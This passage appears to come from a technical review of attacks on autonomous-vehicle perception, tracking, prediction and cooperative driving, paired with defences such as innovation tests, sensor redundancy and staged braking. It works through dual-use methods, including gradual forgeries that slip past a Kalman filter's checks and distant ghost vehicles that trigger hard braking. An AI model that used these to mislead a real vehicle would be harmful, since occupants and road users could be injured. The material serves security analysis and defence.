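| Continuity: how long the error lasts | One frame | Several frames, but not consistently | Every frame |
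| Intensity: how large the error is | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Well beyond ordinary faults |

An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium grade for continuity. High intensity does not always help the attacker. A large error is easier to detect, so GNSS spoofers often start with a small error and let it grow.

A car brakes hard only for an object that will soon be in its way. Nearby objects are harder to fake or hide because they return more lidar points and fill more of the camera image. The errors that are easiest to create therefore often involve objects too far away to cause an immediate reaction.

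### Fusion can correct an error or let it through

If laser pulses erase a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still show the pedestrian. The attack then succeeds only if the fusion software gives the lidar enough weight. Suppose the lidar places another car 3 metres to the left of its true position and the camera places it correctly. The combined error is 2.4 metres if the lidar has 80% of the weight, enough to place the other car in the wrong lane, but 0.6 metres if it has 20%. Lidar normally measures position more accurately than the camera, so designers have good reason to give it more weight, but this also makes it a more useful target.

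Some researchers have designed attacks specifically for systems that fuse data from several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe one that altered only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that the lidar would dominate the fused result. Another attack used a physical object that both the camera and the lidar failed to detect.

Fusion also depends on the sensors providing data from the same moment. The reviewers tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by delaying the lidar data by one second. The detection software, BEVFusion, then misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. If a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, a lidar scan from one second ago shows the vehicle 14 metres farther away than the current camera image does, so the software may fail to match the two readings.

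Published attacks have slowed detection by more than eight seconds in some cases, while earlier tests of badly synchronised sensors usually involved delays of less than half a second. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to lidar delay. A car that checks timestamps could discard a scan that is a second old and slow down, as it would if the lidar had failed.

### Tracking ignores gaps but can preserve a ghost

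A tracker usually needs several detections before it reports a new object, and it keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it. Suppose a tracker processes ten frames a second, confirms an object after three detections in a row and drops it after five misses in a row. Suppose also that an attack has a 60% chance of working in each frame, independent of the other frames.

If the attack creates a false object, the tracker has a 70% chance of confirming it within a second and only a 4% chance of dropping it during the next second. If the attack hides a real object that is already being tracked, the tracker has only a 23% chance of losing it within a second. A false object that is detected intermittently can therefore reach the planner as a steady one, but an attack has to work almost all the time to hide a real object.

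Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Deception* that brief errors had little effect on a simulated car. They put pedestrians in shirts with a flower pattern that made a detector report a stop sign. A single pedestrian never caused the car to stop in ten runs, even though the pattern did affect the detector. Two stationary pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in the camera's view, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The pattern's size mattered as well as how long it stayed in view, because the same pattern stopped the car when the researchers put it on a full-sized sign.

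Trackers also use an object's type, which an attacker can exploit. In another test on nuScenes, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, deleted the car's track along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the vehicle had no predicted path even though the detector had picked it up throughout. The researchers inserted the wrong labels themselves, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could produce them on the road.

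Changing labels contributed to a fatal crash in 2018 that involved no attacker. An Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, about six seconds after detecting her. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software kept switching her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the later stages never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that each time the label changed, the software also disregarded her earlier positions in predicting her path. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

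### How a distant ghost can cause hard braking

Prediction software uses an object's past positions to estimate its speed and lane, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains. A false position that shifts steadily therefore looks like movement. If it shifts by $\delta$ metres per frame, at $f$ frames a second, software that looks $T$ seconds ahead will misplace the object by roughly

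$$\delta f T.$$

A shift of 10 centimetres per frame, at ten frames a second, becomes an error of 3 metres after three seconds.

In one example from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a camouflage pattern on a vehicle looked different from different angles, so the vehicle's detected position shifted by 0.31, 0.63 and then 0.91 metres as the self-driving car moved. The error in the predicted path reached 2.82 metres, and the car braked hard. This is one selected case, so it does not show how often the attack would work.

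Zhang, Luo and colleagues use a ghost vehicle to show why prediction matters. An attacker could directly make the lidar detect a nonexistent vehicle immediately in front of the car. They consider this difficult within 5 metres on modern sensors, because the attacker can inject only a limited number of points across a narrow angle. The attacker could instead create a moving ghost vehicle farther away, whose predicted path crosses the car's.

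Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second. The ghost appears 20 metres ahead in the next lane, with its centre 3.5 metres to the side, and seems to move forward at 5 metres per second. It also drifts towards the car's lane by 10 centimetres per frame, or 1 metre per second. The car would catch up with the ghost after two seconds, when the ghost's centre would be 1.5 metres from the centre of the car's path. Both are about 1.8 metres wide, so they would overlap, and the software predicts a collision.

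If the car reacts after half a second, the gap is 15 metres. To match the ghost's speed and still leave 5 metres, it has to lose 10 metres per second of closing speed within 10 metres:

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 10} = 5 \text{ metres per second squared}.$$

The car brakes hard for an object that is still in another lane. The attacker does not have to place a false point close to the car.

The reviewers think existing lidar spoofing can sustain such a ghost, but they did not test the whole sequence. Sato and colleagues' measurements suggest that sustaining one would be difficult on most newer lidars. Even on the old VLP-16, the false shapes shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans, more than three times the drift in this example. A tracker would smooth out some of that movement, but the ghost's apparent direction would still be uncertain.

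The driving software may also ignore the false movement. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for slow objects. In Apollo, the neural network that researchers have attacked is used only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An earlier attack made prediction software expect a parked car to move, but Apollo would not have made a prediction for it. Another study found it much harder to maintain a prediction error for six frames than for one.

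Another remedy is to give the prediction software a measure of how uncertain each detection is. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems that pass on probabilities instead of a single position. The software then predicts a wider range of paths for a vehicle whose position is uncertain, and the planner can slow down early without treating one path as certain. This caution would neither help nor hinder an attacker who produces a false detection with high confidence.

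### Planning depends on the traffic scene

Even a large prediction error can be harmless. Zhang, Zhang and Mao simulated attacks on shared sensor data. In one, the predicted path of a distant vehicle was wrong by 6.64 metres, but that path curved away from the attacked car and never came within 8 metres of it. In another case, a false lane change passed through tracking and prediction, but the vehicle that seemed to change lanes was far enough ahead for the attacked car to keep driving at 23.2 km/h.

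Other attacks in the same study did change the driving. One false lane change made the car slow to 18.0 km/h, and two attacks that hid a vehicle's approach led to collisions at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. The average prediction error alone would not have distinguished the dangerous cases from the harmless ones, so a researcher also has to check whether the false path crosses the car's path and whether the car has time to respond.

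The harm from a sensor error depends on the driving situation, so a misread stop sign is a convenient demonstration but doesn't show how much harm misreading other signs would cause. Missing a stop sign at a busy junction has an obvious consequence, while misreading a parking sign may have none. The harm from slow detection also depends on how fast two vehicles are approaching each other.

Some attacks work without any false measurement. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers have placed real objects where an overcautious planner would brake or take a detour. Better sensors would not prevent these attacks, because they would still correctly detect the objects.

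### Errors in the car's own position

A wrong estimate of the car's own position or direction can misplace every object on the software's map at once. If the estimated direction is wrong by one degree, the software places an object 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to one side. A parked car may then appear to be in the driving lane.

A changing error in the car's estimated position can also make stationary objects seem to move. If the estimate drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per frame at 10 frames per second, they seem to move at 1 metre per second. Their measured distances from the car may still be correct, so comparing the lidar with the camera might not reveal the problem.

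In their third test on nuScenes, Zhang, Luo and colleagues added errors of less than a metre to the car's position. In the case they report, the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. Like the tests with changed labels and delayed lidar, this test shows a possible failure but does not measure how often it would happen.

Software can also use the shared error to recognise its cause. If every parked car and lamp post appears to drift in the same direction, an error in the car's estimate of its own position is a more likely explanation than all of them moving at once. This check works less well on an empty road, where there are few fixed objects to compare.

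### Why published attacks may not work on a full system

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. This suggests that many published success rates would be lower on a car that combines several kinds of sensors. Most sign-hiding patterns failed on commercial cars, which supports this inference.

Nobody had tested the other 55 attacks against fusion, and some might work against it with modest changes. FusionRipper succeeded in simulation because its designers targeted Apollo's fusion from the start.

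Attackers might also disturb several sensors together. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 12 attack routes that earlier work had largely overlooked, including coordinated attacks on cameras and lidar, or on GNSS and inertial sensors. If two independent attacks each succeed 30% of the time, both succeed only 9% of the time. Using one physical object to mislead both sensors partly avoids this problem, because the attacker does not have to coordinate two devices.

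Tests on real vehicles have not settled the matter. Li and colleagues note that safety precautions often restrict these tests to the sensing software, so they do not examine how the car would drive. On present evidence, published attack rates probably overstate the danger to a car with good sensor fusion, but the lack of fusion tests is not evidence that a manufacturer's own system is secure.

### Networks that drive end to end

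Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving networks, so their graphs do not directly describe these networks. Such a network may have no separate tracker to reject a brief false detection. Most of the recent tests use simulators or recorded drives.

A common simulator measure is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores

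$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42.$$

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026), Tao, Jin and colleagues damaged the camera data, the lidar data or both on 36 simulated routes. TransFuser, a widely studied driving network, combines the two kinds of data according to their content, without estimating whether they are reliable. Tao and Jin's system estimates the reliability of each part of the camera image and lidar scan, and reduces the influence of damaged areas.

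| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the damaged sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Combines both with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Estimates reliability by area | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

When the sensors were weighted equally, adding an undamaged one brought no measurable benefit, as the small differences between the first two rows are within the variation between runs. Both systems did much worse than TransFuser. The reliability estimates improved the score further, but 38.2 is still poor. The comparison omits scores with undamaged sensors, so it cannot show how much performance each system lost.

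The researchers trained the new system on the same types of damage they used in the driving tests, but with different routes and random settings. It barely reacted to a shift in colour, and it could not identify useful areas when a sensor's signal was lost completely. A separate check of sensor health would still be needed.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the cameras. They tested the networks TransFuser and Interfuser with simulated blur, simulated electromagnetic interference and digitally added ghost objects. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. Even intermittent disturbances to the images caused severe failures.

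In the modular systems, by contrast, a tracker can often compensate for a few bad frames. TransFuser plans from the latest sensor data alone, which may partly explain the difference. But the tests used a single 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, so the 99% figure is evidence of a serious weakness, not an estimate for ordinary driving.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for a printed pattern against four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. However, the largest increase in collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%, for two of the planners, which could be as little as one extra collision in six scenes. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate, so this success rate is a poor measure of danger on its own.

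Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured small average errors for Alpamayo R1, but the noise caused larger changes in individual drives. Under the strongest image noise, the planned path shifted by more than about 0.6 metres (root mean square across its points) in 70.6% of drives. The mildest noise caused a shift this large in 18.8%. Some of the new paths may have been just as safe as the originals.

The model was most accurate on clean images when it followed another vehicle, but noise also affected it strongly in those scenes. Its explanations did not reflect the degraded view, and it could state that the lane ahead was clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. Liao and colleagues suggest that models that reason in several steps may accumulate errors because each step builds on the previous one.

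Sahu and colleagues propose a separate program to check the images before the driving network acts on them. It compares images from cameras with overlapping views and looks for sudden changes between successive frames. The program does not need access to the network's internal data, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing system. However, the researchers trained it on the same three attacks they used in their tests, and an unfamiliar attack might not produce the same inconsistencies.

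## Noise, lost data and attacks compared on one example

The Kalman filter for the gap to the car ahead is simple enough to show what each kind of disturbance does. It receives a reading every 0.1 seconds, with a noise σ of 0.5 metres. In the long run, it gives each new reading a weight of 0.181, and its innovations (the differences between readings and predictions) have a σ of 0.55 metres. The innovation test in this section passes 99% of good readings, so it rejects any reading more than 2.58 × 0.55 = 1.42 metres from the prediction.

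### Four disturbances to the same filter

With ordinary noise alone, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of about 0.21 metres. The filter computes the same figure, so the planner can leave the right amount of spare distance.

If the readings stop, the variance grows by 0.01 m² at each step:

$$\sigma_{1\,\text{s}} = \sqrt{0.0452 + 10 \times 0.01} = 0.38 \text{ m}, \qquad \sigma_{5\,\text{s}} = \sqrt{0.0452 + 50 \times 0.01} = 0.74 \text{ m}.$$

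The estimate gets worse, but the computed uncertainty rises with it, and the car can drop back.

If an attacker suddenly adds 3 metres to every reading, the first forged innovation is 5.4σ on average. The test rejects it about 99.8% of the time, and a rejected reading does no more harm at first than a missing one. Without the test, the estimate would move by 0.54 metres at once and by 2.6 metres within a second.

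Each rejection weakens this protection, however, because it raises the filter's uncertainty and so widens the test. After five seconds of rejections, the limit has grown from 1.42 to 2.31 metres, and about one forged reading in five would pass. The filter would then give that reading a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.181. The software should therefore treat a long run of rejections as a sensor failure rather than wait for a reading that passes.

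A patient attacker can avoid most rejections by shifting the readings gradually, as in the GNSS takeover. Suppose the attacker adds 9 centimetres to the first reading, 18 to the second, 27 to the third and so on. The average innovation $\bar\nu$ then settles at the value that moves the estimate by 9 centimetres per reading:

$$0.181\,\bar\nu = 0.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar\nu = 0.50 \text{ m}.$$

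Noise scatters the innovations around 0.50 metres, and about 95% of them stay below the limit of 1.42 metres, so discarding the rest slows the estimate's drift only slightly. After ten seconds the attacker has added 9 metres to the reading, and the estimate, which lags slightly, is wrong by about 8.6 metres. A car trying to keep a 30-metre gap would end up with a gap of about 21 metres.

| Disturbance | Actual error | Error the filter computes (σ) | Innovation test |
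|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.21 m (σ) | 0.21 m | Passes 99% of readings |
| No readings for 5 s | 0.74 m (σ) | 0.74 m | Has nothing to test |
| Sudden 3 m forgery, all readings rejected for 1 s | 0.38 m (σ) | 0.38 m | Rejects 99.8% at the start |
| Forgery growing by 0.09 m per reading, after 10 s | 8.6 m | 0.21 m | Passes 95% of readings |

In the last row, the error is 40 times the filter's computed σ, so a 3σ margin gives no protection.

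Whether an 8.6-metre error is dangerous depends on how much room the car had to begin with. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) measures an attack by the safety margin it removes. In its example, a car at 100 km/h must start braking at least 40 metres before an obstacle and normally starts at 60. An undetected error of 10 metres halves the 20-metre margin, but the car still stops in time. An error of 8.6 metres would leave 11.4 metres of that margin.

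### Adding up the innovations

A test can catch the growing forgery by summing innovations. In a well-tuned filter, they are independent and average zero, so the sum of $n$ innovations has a σ of $0.55\sqrt{n}$. The attack's contribution grows in proportion to $n$, so it eventually exceeds this spread. Suppose the software raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 3.29 standard deviations, which a sum of good innovations would do one time in 1,000. The table shows when the attack's average contribution reaches that limit, counting from the start of the attack.

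| Growth per reading | Average innovation | Readings that pass the single-reading test | Time to alarm | Error in the estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cm | 0.50 m | 95% | 2 s | 1.5 m |
| 3 cm | 0.17 m | 98.7% | 13 s | 3.7 m |
| 1 cm | 0.06 m | 99.0% | 110 s | 11 m |

A slower attack does more damage before the alarm, because the detection time increases by a larger factor than the attack's speed decreases. But the attacker has to keep it up for longer, and keeping a laser on a moving car's lidar for 110 seconds would be far harder than for two.

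In practice, the test would also do worse than the table shows. The software doesn't know when an attack began, so it has to check sums of several lengths, and every extra check adds false alarms. More importantly, the sensor would measure the same growth of 1 centimetre per reading if the car ahead were pulling away at 10 centimetres per second. That happens all the time, so this filter would raise constant alarms in ordinary traffic.

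Practical filters solve the traffic problem by estimating the closing speed as well as the gap. But such a filter would treat the 9-centimetre forgery as a car pulling away at 0.9 metres per second. Its average innovation would return to zero, so adding up innovations for longer would not reveal the attack. An attacker could also avoid the brief disturbance at the start by building up the false speed gradually.

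### Why some attacks are undetectable

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general rule that an attack is undetectable if some normal situation would have produced the same readings. A car with one gap sensor cannot distinguish a gap that grows by 0.9 metres per second from forged readings that show the same growth. Better software can't help, because its input is identical in both cases.

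How much an attacker can hide depends on which readings the detector compares. To fool a detector that compares only readings taken at the same moment, the attacker has to keep those readings consistent with each other. If the detector also compares readings over time, they must also describe a possible motion, which is harder to forge. A false position that jumps from place to place immediately fails this check.

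The car could also test its sensors actively, for example by braking lightly and checking that the measured gap grows as expected. This would expose an attacker who replays an old recording, but not one who adds a slowly growing error to live readings, because those readings still respond to braking. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a test reveals nothing that passive monitoring over time would miss.

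Their attacker knows the whole system and its exact state at every moment, which few real attackers would. Their model is also linear, so the effects of the forgery and of the real motion add up. The result therefore shows when detection must fail, but not how easily an attacker could create those conditions on a road. However, real sensors are noisy, and the noise can hide a small error that would be detectable in the noise-free model.

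### How many false sensors a car can correct

A second kind of sensor often makes a forgery detectable. If a radar measures the closing speed directly and finds that it is zero, the growing gap must be false, or the radar is wrong. Adding sensors helps much less against attacks than against noise, though. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that no method can guarantee the exact state once an attacker controls half of the sensors or more. With $p$ sensors, the largest number of corrupted ones that software can correct is at best

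$$q_{\max} = \lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to sensors that all measure the gap with a noise σ of 0.5 metres.

| Sensors | Error of the average from independent noise | Corrupted sensors that software can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 m | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 m | 1 |
| 5 | 0.22 m | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05 m | 49 |

If two of four sensors show a gap of 30 metres and the other two show 20, the software cannot determine from the readings alone which pair is false. It has the same problem with 100 sensors split evenly, although averaging that many readings would remove nearly all the noise.

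The sensors in a car don't all measure the same thing, so the real limit can be lower than half. The car can correct $q$ corrupted sensors if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $2q$ are removed. To see why, suppose two different states, A and B, would give the same readings on all but $2q$ sensors, which we split into two groups of $q$. If the car is in state A and an attacker forges the first group to match B, the car receives exactly the same data as if it were in state B and the attacker had forged the second group to match A.

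The condition is also sufficient. If two explanations each attribute errors to at most $q$ sensors, they must agree on the remaining sensors, of which there are at least $p-2q$. If these sensors determine the state, whichever sensors they are, both explanations give the same state.

Suppose a car has a lidar and a camera that measure the gap, and a radar that in this example measures only the closing speed. The car can't correct one false gap reading, although the formula might suggest that three sensors are enough. Removing the lidar and the camera leaves only the speed, from which the gap can't be calculated. If the lidar shows 30 metres and the camera 20, both can fit the radar's speed, so the car can detect an error but can't identify which sensor is wrong. A third sensor measuring the gap would allow it to do so.

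Detecting an attack on $q$ sensors requires only that the state can still be determined after any $q$ sensors are removed. Two gap sensors are therefore enough to raise an alarm, while three are needed to correct the error. Pasqualetti and colleagues find the same doubling, in that some attack on $k$ components cannot be identified exactly when some attack on up to $2k$ components cannot be detected.

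Taking more readings over time doesn't help much against attacks either. Averaging more readings keeps reducing independent noise, but Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of attacked sensors that can be corrected for stops rising after $n$ readings from each sensor, where $n$ is the number of quantities in the state. If the state is a gap and a closing speed, $n$ is two.

Finding the corrupted sensors can also be slow. The best method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data, and each added sensor doubles the number of possible sets. Six sensors give 64 sets, which is manageable, but a hundred sensors give too many to check. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total disagreement, but it guarantees a correct answer only under a stricter condition.

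Their proofs leave out noise and assume the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The sensor count is also of little use if one action corrupts several sensors. Three lidars of the same model might all fail under one kind of laser attack, so a designer can't assume an attacker will affect only one.

### Comparisons in the same driving test

Few studies compare noise, delay and attacks in the same driving test. Most published comparisons are between lost messages and false ones. The tools for a wider comparison exist, however. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a test system for racing software that can apply delay, a constant offset and random noise to the same data.

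van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, simulated a line of eight cars with gaps of 5 to 20 metres. They compared jamming with false positions, speeds and accelerations sent by one of the followers, and repeated this for three controllers. The controllers differed considerably, but either jamming or false data could disrupt each of them. The researchers warn that switching to ordinary cruise control after jamming may not be enough, since the cars can already be too close together for it. Their jamming blocked every message, which makes it a worst case.

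In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), Gupta, Ard and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a real self-driving car as it followed a simulated one on a 230-metre test lane. They first flooded a roadside radio unit with network traffic and measured the resulting delays, then reproduced delays of up to two seconds in the driving tests. The simulated car sent either its current status or its planned motion for the next 16 seconds.

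Seven of the 13 attack scenarios ended in a simulated collision when the follower received only status messages, mostly at delays above about one second, but none did when it received planned motion. If a message is one second old, the follower can skip the first second of the plan and use the rest. One version of the software explicitly corrected for delay in this way and assumed that the other car would stop once the plan ran out. It kept safe gaps but braked and accelerated harder, with control effort up to 109% above normal, compared with up to 76% for the version without the correction.

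Gupta and colleagues did not test correcting status messages for their age, which would probably also have reduced the collisions. Their attacker could only delay honest messages. If the sender were dishonest, a 16-second plan could make matters worse, because it would contain more information that the sender could falsify.

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, compared nine groups of message attacks in the same simulated traffic. Of 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers and 150 others changed speed in response to messages. There were 66 collisions without an attack, 105 when attackers sent false speeds, 65 when they sent a flood of messages, and 61 when they sent replayed or outdated data.

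In one collision, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second, and the car behind accelerated into it. The effects of false data could also spread through accurate messages. One car started moving because of a false report and accurately broadcast its new speed, which made a second car accelerate.

Each case ran only once. If collisions were independent, counts near 66 would vary by about eight from run to run, so only the increase from false speeds stands out. But only 17 of the 105 collisions in that case involved a car that was acting on attacked data at the time. The simulation also ran without the simulator's own safe-speed check while cars followed commands based on messages. In this design, false speeds can cause more collisions than a flood of messages, but the counts are not estimates of accident rates.

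*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compares errors in what the sensing software passes to the driving software, whatever their cause. It uses 18,356 simulated runs of a car crossing a street with five approaching vehicles. Every run included ordinary sensor noise, and a little over half could also contain one other type of error.

| Added error | Odds of a collision compared with noise alone |
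|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A region 40° to 60° wide is hidden | 4.9 times |
| Directions are wrong by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| Data arrive about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

About 1% of the runs with noise alone ended in a collision. The table understates how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once per run whether to add the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so most of those runs contained no added error. The ranking also depends on the error sizes the researchers chose. For example, a two-second delay might have ranked much higher.

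These tests make it hard to rank the causes by danger. Replayed or outdated messages did not raise the number of collisions in Gaber and colleagues' simulation, but late messages caused simulated crashes in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where the car relied on messages to follow the car ahead. It is more useful to compare disturbances by whether the software detects the problem and has enough distance left to respond.

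### Choosing a response

The next table compares the disturbances on the points that matter for this choice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator that similarly distinguishes faults by pattern and duration. Some faults keep a fixed pattern over a run of frames, and others have a new pattern in each frame.

| Disturbance | Statistical pattern | Duration | Does the car notice? | Cars hit together | Typical harm | Suitable response |
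|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Mostly independent errors around zero | Always present | Yes, its spread is known | One at a time | Less comfort, larger gaps | Filter |
| Glare, fog and dirt | Persistent errors and missed objects | Seconds to hours | Sometimes too late | All cars in the same weather, or one dirty car | Late braking | Slow down, rely more on radar |
| Lost or late messages | Gaps in runs, old data | A tenth of a second to hours | Usually | One car to a whole fleet | Blocked traffic, unsafe short gaps | Widen the gap, continue on the car's own sensors |
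| Jamming | Stronger noise or no signal | While the jammer is in range | Usually | All receivers in range | No position fix or no messages | Use other sensors, slow down |
| Spoofing, altered scenes and false messages | Chosen by the attacker | Under a second to minutes | Often not | Usually one, sometimes many | Wrong braking or steering | Distrust the source, slow down, stop if no reliable source remains |
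| Break-in | Commands that don't fit the car's own plan | Until someone removes the intruder | Often not | One car or a whole fleet | Any movement the car can make | Stop the car with a separate computer, cut off access |

Li and colleagues similarly distinguish jamming from spoofing for a car with a human driver. When jamming stops a sensor from receiving anything, the car can warn the driver, and it probably keeps its speed until the driver takes over. Spoofing triggers no warning, so the driver has no reason to take over. In a driverless car, the software has to detect spoofing without such a warning and respond to both attacks without a driver.

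Distrusting a source works best if the car can manage without it. *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026) treats noise and forgery as separate parts of one car-following model. In this model, the radar's error has a known maximum, while an attacker can alter the command that the car ahead sends by radio. The software estimates the original command. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) instead describes a line of cars that rearranges itself to isolate the one sending false data.

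In simulations for *A CAD Framework for Simulation of Network Level Attack on Platoons* (2022), cars that received data from more neighbours were more resilient to one false sender.

Engineers can also limit in advance which sensors can affect the brakes. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) presents a way to prove that a compromised sensor cannot change whether a car meets a safety requirement. Its simplest example is that steering and braking should not depend on the cabin thermometer. Such a proof doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it can't help with a lidar or camera that the car needs to see the road.

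### Wrong diagnoses and attacks on the safe stop

The right response to one disturbance can be the wrong one for another. Suppose the filter adjusts its noise settings automatically, as some do, and an attacker adds the 9-centimetre forgery. The forged innovations have an average square of

$$0.55^2 + 0.50^2 = 0.55 \text{ m}^2,$$

about 1.8 times the normal value. If the software attributes this to noise and raises both of its noise variances by that factor, the limit of the innovation test grows from 1.42 to about 1.9 metres. About 99.5% of the forged readings would then pass a test designed to pass 99% of good ones.

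The opposite mistake is to treat noise as an attack. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller that switches to an unaffected input when it detects an attack. The paper warns that sensor noise can make the controller switch back and forth rapidly, which could make the car's motion unstable. A car can also discard data from the wrong sensor, as Apollo's filter did when it rejected correct lidar positions and followed the forged GNSS ones.

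Stopping seems like the safe choice when the diagnosis is uncertain, but it has a cost. If $\pi$ is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping is better than continuing only if

$$\pi \times \text{harm from continuing under attack} > \text{harm from stopping}.$$

If stopping in a motorway lane does a tenth of the harm of driving on a forged position, the car should stop once $\pi$, the probability that the position is forged, exceeds 10%. Suppose attacks occur once in a million hours of driving, and the detector catches 95% of them but gives a false alarm every 1,000 hours. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so $\pi$ after an alarm is about 0.1% and the car should keep moving.

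A second check that confirms 95% of attacks but only 1% of false alarms would raise the probability of an attack to about 8%. A third such check would raise it to about 90%. These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes, but heavy spray might well cause all three to fail. The car can slow down while it makes the checks, because a modest drop in speed does little harm if the alarm is false and helps under almost every diagnosis.

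An attacker may also want the car to stop. Forging an obstacle to trigger emergency braking can be easier than steering a car off the road, because the attacker doesn't have to stay hidden. If the car stopped every time its attack detector raised an alarm, it would be even easier to exploit, because a crude forgery that the detector recognised immediately would stop the car just as well as a convincing one. With jamming or false messages, one attacker might stop every car in range.

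Ignoring doubtful obstacles would be worse, because some are real. The car can instead brake in stages. From 50 km/h, it needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and about 14 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If only one sensor shows an obstacle 60 metres ahead, gentle braking stops the car in time, even after a half-second reaction time. The other sensors have several seconds to confirm or rule out the obstacle, and the driver behind has more time to react. If the obstacle first appears 20 metres ahead, the car has to brake hard at once, whether or not the obstacle is real.
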